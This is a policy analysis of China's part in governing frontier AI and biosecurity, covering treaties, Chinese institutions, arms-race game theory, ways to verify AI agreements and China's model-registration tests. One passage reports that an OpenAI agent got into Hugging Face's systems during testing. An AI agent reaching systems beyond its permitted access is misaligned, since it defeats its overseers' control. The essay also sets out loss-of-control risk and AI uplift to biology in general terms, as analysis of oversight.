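# China's part in the global governance of frontier AI and biosecurity, and what it means for catastrophic risk

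## The treaties, bodies and risks at issue

Most of the companies that build the world's strongest AI models are in China and the United States, and both countries have large biotechnology industries. Governments have binding treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and a binding duty to report dangerous outbreaks. On advanced AI, they have declarations, expert panels and a few young organisations with little or no power to compel a state. China is a party to the treaties and takes part in the AI talks. How much this lowers the risk of a global catastrophe depends partly on what these agreements and organisations can do, and partly on who in Beijing can carry out China's promises.

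### Terms

Catastrophic risk means the chance of an event that kills or harms people on a global or near-global scale, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control of advanced AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by researchers in Beijing with contributors from Chinese companies and foreign universities, defines frontier AI somewhat more broadly. Its definition is based on capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or computing power, and includes specialised models and agents (AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools).

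The emphasis differs more on catastrophe. The World Internet Conference centres its "catastrophic and existential" category on loss of control, deception and self-replication. It covers engineered pandemics mainly under a fourth item, the spread of dangerous capabilities, and leaves out military AI altogether. Chinese and American officials may therefore mean different events when they say "catastrophic AI risk".

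Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and alter. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with copies that others have downloaded.

Translation adds a further difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which usually concerns accidents, and "security", which usually concerns deliberate harm. For example, the same 2021 Chinese law is called the "Law on Biosafety and Biosecurity" in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), a page from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the "Biosecurity Law" in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office.

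### How AI bears on biology

Chat models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can explain published methods, plan a procedure and work out why an experiment failed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, which takes know-how that scientists usually acquire only through laboratory work. China was among the over 30 governments and organisations that nominated advisers to the report.

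A high test score does not establish uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other tools. Early trials compared people who had a chat model with people who had only the internet, and found little or no effect. But the samples were small and the models soon became outdated. A later study by the American developer Anthropic found that a model without its usual safeguards helped people substantially on stand-in tasks. Researchers use stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, partly because a realistic trial could violate the Biological Weapons Convention or national security law, so the uncertainty will probably persist. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

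Biological design tools are software trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to propose new sequences with chosen properties. Researchers have used one to generate a significantly modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. Many designs fail, so users still need a laboratory to build and test them. One survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found safeguards in only 3% of 375 tools. Another study rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open source.

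Experts still dispute whether chat models mainly help novices and design tools mainly help experts. The distinction is weakening anyway, because general-purpose agents can now operate the specialised tools for a user. A design from either kind of system harms nobody until someone makes the organism. Buying synthetic DNA is probably the easiest way to make a modified pathogen, so biosecurity specialists emphasise synthesis screening, in which makers of DNA and RNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is.

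### Three routes by which China's conduct changes the risk

China affects catastrophic risk most directly through dangers that begin inside the country. A pathogen could escape from a Chinese laboratory, someone could misuse one, or a Chinese AI model could help a user do harm or act outside its operators' control. If the model is open-weight, the user could be in any country. Chinese law, laboratory practice and company testing affect these risks without any international agreement. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan argues that what the U.S. and Chinese governments do at home matters more for now than any deal between them, and that contact is mainly useful for warning of new risks and sharing ways to test models.

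American laboratories and developers expose everyone else to the same risks. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during testing. The centre says an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the agent.

A race between the United States and China could raise the risk even if neither is inclined to be careless. Suppose two developers each need three months to test a new model properly, and each expects the other to release first. Both have a reason to stop testing after one month, and their governments have a reason to let them. There are signs of a similar pressure in Washington. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable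 models before release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that some still fear this is a licensing regime in disguise, especially where policymakers see regulation as a handicap against China.

China's State Council Information Office states that China does not and will not engage in an AI arms race, and in the same sentence that China is advancing its "military intelligence". This is a government's description of its own intentions, so it is weak evidence of whether China is racing. A stronger objection to the race argument is that American companies also compete with one another, and would hurry to some extent even if China had no AI industry. How much of the haste is due to competition with China depends on how close each side believes the other to be.

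The last route is the reach of international rules. If DNA suppliers in most countries screen their orders but those in one large country do not, a malicious buyer can order from that country. Limits on open-weight releases have the same weakness, since a model released in one country can be downloaded in another within minutes. China's membership closes such gaps only if Chinese authorities enforce the rules, and other governments need verification (checking, by inspection, data or technical means, that a party keeps an agreement) to know whether they do. Wider membership can also weaken the rules themselves, because where members decide by consensus, each additional government can hold out for weaker terms.

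The same policy can both lower and raise the risk. Restrictions on chip exports might delay dangerous capabilities in Chinese models, but they might also convince Beijing that it is in a race it has to win without American suppliers. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators already argue that more restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

### What each treaty and body can do

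The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. China joined in November 1984, and the convention had 189 parties in July 2024. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Their December 2019 meeting ended without an agreed final report.

The convention has no inspectors. It relies instead on confidence-building measures, yearly reports in which members describe their highest-containment laboratories, outbreaks, biodefence research, vaccine plants and relevant laws. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has filed one every year since 1989. Regular filing shows that a government takes part, but not that its reports are complete, because nobody visits the laboratories to check.

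A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where China, like the other four permanent members, has a veto. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate the alleged use of biological or chemical weapons, and China nominates specialists and laboratories to the roster for these investigations. A suspected secret programme would not qualify for such an investigation unless a weapon had allegedly been used.

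In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's seven topics include verification and transparency. It met for the ninth time in August 2026 and had five negotiating days left to finish its report for the 2027 review conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegations had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments but still disagreed sharply over transfer controls. Some wanted easier access to materials and know-how, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse transfers.

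The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has an inspection system, which the BWC lacks. It entered into force in April 1997 and had 193 parties in July 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), also from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Members declare their relevant sites, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants, and the State Council Information Office claims that no other member has received more. These figures are much better evidence than a statement of good intentions because an international body carried out the inspections and holds its own records of them, but they are mostly evidence about declared sites. Copying the system for biology would be hard because a small sample of a pathogen can grow into a large stock, and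 equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons.

The International Health Regulations cover outbreaks of any origin. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. WHO can ask a government to verify reports from other sources, and can declare an emergency and issue recommendations. But it can't enter a country without consent or punish a government that stays silent. Other countries therefore depend on the state where an outbreak starts to report it early and honestly.

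AI has no equivalent of even that duty. Governments have held summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and in India in 2026, which produced declarations and voluntary commitments. The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which by design makes no specific policy recommendations. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk, but neither can bind a state or inspect a developer. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, has hardly any record to judge because 29 countries signed its founding agreement only in July 2026.

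A stronger international body would have little to build on at the national level. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. A duty to report AI accidents internationally would require most of these countries to provide information they do not yet reliably collect at home.

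### Who decides in China

Political power in China lies with the Communist Party, even when a state ministry signs a document. Xi Jinping and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee are at the top. Below them, Party commissions set direction for whole fields, and below those, ministries and agencies write nearly all the rules. The table combines the accounts of Sheehan and the Asia Society, both from mid-2026. Sheehan warns that parts of his account are informed speculation, because outsiders can see little of the bureaucracy's internal rivalries.

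| Body | Part in AI policy | Leadership above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Main author and enforcer of binding AI rules; runs the registration and pre-release testing of models | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planner; coordinates AI policy among ministries, a role the leadership never made public | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang by portfolio; Vice Premier He Lifeng through his former colleagues there |
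| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on the long-term direction of science; funds major projects | Central Science and Technology Commission, under Ding Xuexiang |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses, standards and technical testing | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international AI talks | Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
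| People's Liberation Army | Tracks commercial AI advances for military use | Central Military Commission, under Xi |

The Chinese officials whom foreigners meet often can't make the rest of the government keep a commitment. According to the Asia Society, the foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the CAC, the planners or the military, and no Chinese body has both the skill to judge a frontier model's dangers and the authority to act on its findings. It finds a similar gap in Washington, where the government's main testing centre for AI models has no power over their release. If that is right, a CAC regulation is better evidence of what Chinese companies will have to do than a diplomat's speech.

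Biology is handled separately, with the foreign ministry as the contact point for the BWC. It shares implementation with the ministries of defence, science and technology, public security, and agriculture and rural affairs, together with the National Health Commission and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The foreign ministry also lists the commerce ministry and the customs administration, which help control exports. The health commission and the disease-control administration under it also oversee the surveillance that any outbreak notice to WHO would rely on.

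The foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control handles both AI and biological weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Biological Overview* lists China's BWC contact point there as of 2009, and the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, records the department's deputy head speaking for China at a recent BWC workshop. According to Sheehan, the department's head now also holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not the arms control department, led China's side in the first official AI talks with the United States, in Geneva in May 2024, with support from the science, planning, cyberspace and industry authorities. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw those talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship.

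The military operates separately from the civilian system. Its science and technology commission has its own teams that look for useful commercial breakthroughs and pass their assessments up through a parallel channel. The defence ministry has a seat in the BWC mechanism, but the Central Military Commission commands the armed forces. A Chinese promise about military AI or biodefence research would need the Central Military Commission's consent, which neither the diplomats nor the civilian regulators can give.

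## What theory says about agreement between rivals

Even if the Central Military Commission and every ministry in Beijing backed a promise, China would still need a reason to keep it. Political scientists use simple game theory models to work out when rivals have such a reason. The models can't predict what China or the United States will do, but they show which facts determine whether a promise is worth keeping.

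### An example with invented payoffs

Suppose two rival states each choose between restraint (say, testing every frontier model fully before release) and racing. The table shows invented payoffs for one state, and the other faces the same choice. The two rows for racing are based on different assumptions about how much a state gains by racing alone.

| This state's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
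|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, with a small gain from racing alone | 3 | 2 |
| Race, with a large gain from racing alone | 5 | 2 |

When the gain is small, restraint yields 4p on average, where p is the chance that the other side restrains, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p exceeds 2/3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together unless one runs off after a rabbit. Neither state wants to cheat, but a state that puts the other's chance of restraint at only 60% will still race.

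With the large gain, racing yields 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any possible p. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but when both race, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by breaking the deal.

Verification can help deter cheating. Suppose the other side detects cheating with probability d and then races too, so the cheating side gets 2 instead of 5. Cheating then yields an expected 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d, so restraint holds when d is at least 1/3. Inspectors can miss most violations and still deter them, provided they catch the rest before the cheating side has built an unbeatable lead.

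Inspectors also see secrets unrelated to what they came to check. Let c be each side's loss from this exposure, and assume that a cheat avoids the loss by hiding its valuable work from them. Restraint is then worth 4 − c, and the detection rate d has to reach (1 + c)/3. If c is 1, the required rate doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. The agreement also has to be worth more than an open race, which is worth 2, so c has to be below 2 even if detection is perfect.

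Repetition can also help sustain restraint. If the states face the same choice repeatedly, and each responds to cheating by racing permanently, restraint holds as long as each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This would not work if the first state to build very advanced AI won permanently, because there would be no next round.

### The security dilemma

The stag hunt shows how two states can end up in a race that neither wants. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that this is so common because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. An AI system that finds flaws in a country's own computer networks poses a similar problem because it can also find flaws in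 other countries' networks.

Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when joint restraint brings more benefit, mutual racing does more harm, cheating gains less, being cheated hurts less, and each side is more confident that the other will cooperate. He thinks fear of being cheated is the strongest driver of the dilemma. In the stag hunt above, if the payoff for restraining alone were 1 instead of 0, a state would need only 1/2 confidence in its rival, down from 2/3. A state with a margin of safety can wait and see. American advisers debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about whether the country had such a margin. Some thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while others thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Much of the argument over AI is the same disagreement, now about the danger of falling some months behind a rival.

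Jervis shows why a more frightening race might not always make rivals more likely to agree. If mutual racing becomes the worst outcome for both, the game turns into Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it won't stop. Two governments that both believed an AI race would end in disaster might agree to halt, or each might hold out for the other to halt first.

Jervis sees two partial remedies. Inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning, though it can't guarantee that a peaceful state will stay peaceful. States can also break a large bargain into small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats on one.

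### The trade-off between transparency and secrecy

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states agree to inspection far less often than its usefulness would suggest. In its model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches, and the watcher can respond by building up its own arms or by going to war. Letting inspectors in makes cheating easier to detect, but it can also give the watcher an advantage in a conflict. A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

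The cost c in the example understates this problem because it counts only the loss to the state whose secrets are exposed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the rival also gains from those secrets and may itself break the deal. Coe and Vaynman also show that without this risk from openness, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

The historical cases fit the theory fairly well. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, so outside analysts who took the obstruction as proof of a hidden arsenal were wrong. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The 1987 treaty became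 possible after negotiators narrowed the inspectors' access. With one device, inspectors could check whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without learning the details of permitted ones.

The trade-off gets worse when the banned activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or similar to civilian work, and when it happens near other secrets. Closed societies have more to hide, so they lose more by opening up. A trusted third party could in principle see everything and report only violations. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be such a party, but American intelligence reportedly infiltrated their operation.

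### A race in which knowledge raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) focuses on the risk that the race itself ends in an accident, which none of the games above includes. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose, and otherwise causes a disaster.

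In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model solves for the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that ratio is above 1, where μ is the width of the range of capabilities, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety level at its margin over the runner-up divided by e, so a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

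Setting μ at 1.5 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Knowing more about everyone's progress doubles the danger in the top row. When the teams are less hostile, full openness is slightly safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest. The percentages come from arbitrary inputs, so they show what could happen but don't estimate the real risk.

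In the model, it is dangerous for developers to know who is ahead. This is not an argument against inspection, because the model contains no agreement to verify, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. But it does suggest that inspectors should report whether a developer ran its safety tests, but not how well its next AI system performs.

### Objections to the models

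All of these models treat a state as one person with one set of preferences. That fits neither China's divided bureaucracy nor the United States, where private companies decide when most AI models are released. Leaders also can't bind their successors, as Jervis points out, which can hinder or help agreement. According to New Books Network's page on her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

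The missile treaty shows how much internal divisions matter. Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Exposure would have hurt the generals badly but done the country little harm. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics blocks deals only because the security trade-off is usually severe, which gives hawks a good case. I think their own example weakens that claim, at least on the Soviet side, where the shift came largely because different people were judging the risk.

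The other objection is that nobody knows the payoffs. Whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5 depends on how long a lead in AI lasts and what a government can do with it. The lower number is more plausible if rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, and the higher number is more plausible if a short lead brings lasting military superiority. Governments act on their own guesses, which can differ. Jervis notes that between the wars France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did.

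Rivals can also overlook an option. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both built, but left out the possibility that neither would build.

These doubts limit what an analyst can infer from a state's behaviour. A state that races out of fear looks much like one that races for advantage, so an analyst cannot tell from a Chinese build-up alone which game Beijing thinks it is playing. Mistaking either motive for the other is dangerous. Jervis blames part of Britain's policy in the 1930s on its readiness to see Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances.

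Some dangers may pose no dilemma. A country with a careless laboratory is likely to suffer the first deaths from a leak, so better precautions could be in its interest whatever other countries do. In the stag hunt, restraint would always be the best choice if the payoff from restraining alone were above 2. Countries don't need a treaty to reduce that part of the risk, although a government may still need persuading that the danger is real.

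### What inspectors could see in AI and in biology

The sizes of d and c depend heavily on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely each technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they would see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread. Technologies with both problems fall into what the paper calls a "dead zone", where agreements almost never emerge. Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology since 1953 there, along with cyber weapons and drones. The Biological Weapons Convention is the one exception, and they consider it flawed because of its verification problems.

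They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, and suggest that governments limit how states use such technologies instead of which ones they possess. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done. That is probably too late for an engineered pandemic.

Their forecast for AI is less well supported than their account of history. They assume that inspectors would have to look inside AI systems to tell military from civilian ones. But a rule that developers must test every model above a certain size could apply to both, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Their data also leave out components such as microprocessors, although most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the chips.

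Chips are much easier to count than algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. They compare eight proposals and divide the work into keeping known sites within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible now, since governments could shut down a site or halt chip production as a last resort. But they set aside questions of law and sovereignty, and China and the United States would each have to let foreigners into their most valuable facilities.

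Finding hidden chips is the weak point in verification. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research organisation Epoch AI, working from public sources and looking only for large sites, located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could identify which companies owned 15.7 million of them. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better, but nobody outside them knows by how much.

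In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most of the other methods the paper reviews need years of research. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a violator could spread one training run across many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so a rule that covered only the largest data centres would miss it.

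Other work tries to reduce c. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent verification methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review. In one method, devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips and check it against what the developer declared, without exposing the model or code. The idea resembles the missile sensor of 1987. The researchers think a cheat could probably get around the methods that rely on chips and devices until research advances substantially. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary espionage could begin sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

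These proposals cover the use of thousands of chips over several months, such as training a frontier model, but not what someone later does with a downloaded copy on a few machines. Many biological design tools probably fall outside them too. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous capability requires, more of the dangerous work will be done in buildings too small for a satellite to pick out.

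Biological violations are already hard to detect, because a small laboratory with ordinary medical equipment has neither the cooling plant nor the electricity demand that reveals a data centre. Inspectors who looked closely enough to find a violation would also see a company's trade secrets. The few highest-containment laboratories are easier to monitor because governments declare their locations. I therefore expect d to be moderate for large AI projects if inspectors get access, and low for a small, hidden biological programme even if they do.

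### What an analyst has to estimate

The models reduce the question of cooperation with China to a handful of quantities. Each needs a separate estimate for AI and for biology, and for Beijing and Washington:

- The chance that the other side will restrain itself, judged mainly from past compliance and from rules it enforces at home.
- The gain from racing alone, and whether it exceeds the gain from joint restraint. For AI this depends mostly on how long a lead lasts.
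- The loss from being cheated, including how far a state could fall behind and still recover.
- The cost of mutual racing, including the added chance of a catastrophe.
- The chance of detecting a violation, and how soon, for sites of different sizes.
- The secrets that inspection would expose, and who inside each state would bear the loss.
- The number of serious competitors, the hostility between them, and how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions.
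- The share of each country's laboratories, companies and armed forces that the officials who sign an agreement can actually control.

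## China's domestic rules on AI risk, and how to read them

The rules a government already enforces at home are some of the best evidence of whether it would keep a promise to other countries. China has several binding rules on AI. Its committees, institutes and scholars also publish many documents on AI risk that no company has to obey, and press reports often confuse the two. An analyst therefore needs to know who issued a document before judging what it proves.

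### Which documents carry weight

Ng's talk *AI Policy in China*, based on research by the Beijing group Concordia AI, sorts the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The table adds the Party above those layers, and think tanks and the press below them.

| Kind of document | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision or leader's speech | Xi Jinping's speech on AI, July 2026 | Sets priorities for officials, but no specific duty for companies |
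| Law | Cybersecurity Law, amended October 2025 | Binding, though some articles only list what the state will support |
| Ministry rule | Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding on companies, with a regulator to enforce it |
| Ministry guidelines | Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Official expectations, usually without penalties of their own |
| Standard or technical framework | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Voluntary, unless the state makes it mandatory |
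| Think-tank paper | A state institute's AI safety report, November 2025 | None, though its writers may advise a ministry |
| Press or expert commentary | A scholar's article on a regulator's website | None |

Many errors come from placing a document too high in this ranking. For example, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) to "the Chinese government". Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260, a committee that drafts technical standards, issued the framework itself, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator. A company can ignore such a framework without breaking the law.

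A commentary on the CAC's website presented the 2025 version of the framework as a defence of humanity's long-term survival. According to China Daily, the writer was a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The regulator was willing to publish the commentary, but that is weaker evidence than a decision by the regulator.

Documents that rank below a ministry rule also matter. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview on a Hangzhou news site, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares the framework to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, even though it is not mandatory. Standards bodies also quickly turn such documents into detailed requirements. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that within four months TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry out its first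 framework.

Omissions are harder to interpret. The government's arms control white paper of November 2025 links AI to dual-use chemicals but does not mention AI in its section on biological weapons. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, suggests that the drafters may have mentioned chemicals only to publicise a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had co-hosted. Other Chinese agencies had already raised the biological risk from AI.

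### Safety or security?

In the third framework, TC260 calls on its readers to 严守安全底线 and to act promptly on risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. The Chinese phrase has two equally correct translations:

- "Strictly hold the safety bottom line." An English reader would think of a developer that refuses to release a model because it might cause an accident.
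- "Strictly hold the security bottom line." The same reader would now think of a state guarding against enemies and unrest.

The rest of the sentence doesn't settle the matter, since it covers both national security and human survival. In the official English version, *anquan* becomes "safety" in the framework's title and part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

Looking at which dangers a document lists is more useful. The third framework's list of *anquan* risks includes the possibility that foreign export controls could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Few English speakers would call that an AI safety problem. If an American negotiator proposed "AI safety" talks, the Chinese side could put chip restrictions on the agenda and cite the framework in support.

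Chinese officials also often use the word "controllable", which has an equally flexible meaning. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's July 2026 speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In a single sentence in September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson promised both to hold the bottom line of "security" and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026).

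Some of the material that could clear up these ambiguities is closed to outsiders. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Xi's fullest remarks on AI before July 2026 came in Politburo study sessions, and the public saw only summaries. Outsiders can read the published rules but see much less of the arguments behind them or how officials apply them to particular companies.

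### What the leaders have said

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI *anquan* ("safety" or "security"), but it did so in a single clause and named no specific danger. Early in 2025 one of China's seven most senior officials warned of unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to AI Safety in China. That April, Xi called for emergency planning for AI.

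Xi went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that he said AI should "always remain under human control". He also called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response mechanisms. Arcesati says this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. He had raised the same danger at a Politburo session in January, but about future technologies in general.

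Analysts disagree about what the change means. Arcesati is not convinced that Xi shares foreign safety researchers' fear that a system will pursue goals its makers did not intend. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech treated preserving human judgement and power as part of human control. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another DigiChina contributor, thinks Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. She thinks it now has more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns, but she leaves open whether action will follow.

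Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. But in the same speech Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI.

### Laws, and the law that does not exist

In October 2025 China revised its 2017 Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added Article 20, which covers AI. Under the article, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power. It will also improve ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and *anquan* oversight, which AI Safety in China translates as "safety/security oversight". The article belongs to a chapter on what the state promotes and gives developers no new duties.

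China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans have been vaguer. In August 2026 the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, a stage that comes well before a bill.

Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law have written their own drafts. In early 2026 both groups published proposals that address extreme risks, including loss of control. Zhou Hui, who leads the Academy group, wants a "safety valve" that would give the State Council explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of a dangerous AI technology, subject to strict criteria. The leadership could probably stop a Chinese company without such a law, but Zhou's proposal would set out in advance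 when the government should step in.

These drafts are easy to overrate. Zhou himself acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether a comprehensive law is needed. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that academic debates about AI governance seem to have limited influence on policy, and that the CAC has been in no hurry to write new binding rules since it finished those on generative AI.

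### How a company registers a model

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Chinese companies had held back chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished the text, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Any such service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to go through a security assessment and registration, and in practice this includes every major chatbot. The process has four steps:

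1. The company that offers the service applies to the CAC's office in its province. A company that builds on somebody else's registered model can use a shorter local procedure.
2. The company tests the model itself or hires an outside assessor. It submits the results along with details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the application, puts its own questions to the model and forwards the case to Beijing.
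4. The CAC makes the final decision. It publishes a list of registered services, and each company has to display its registration number.

TC260 set out the tests in a 2024 technical document, and a national standard with largely the same requirements replaced it in 2025. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The 5% limit discourages companies from passing by blocking every sensitive subject.

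The 31 risks begin with violations of "core socialist values", such as incitement to subversion. The others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct, harm to people's legal rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields. Neither biological weapons nor loss of control has its own entry, although a ban on terrorist content could cover some requests about weapons. The pass marks would also be too lenient for biology. A chatbot that gives an offensive answer one time in ten is an embarrassment, but a single answer that gives a capable terrorist the missing step in a procedure might be enough to enable an attack.

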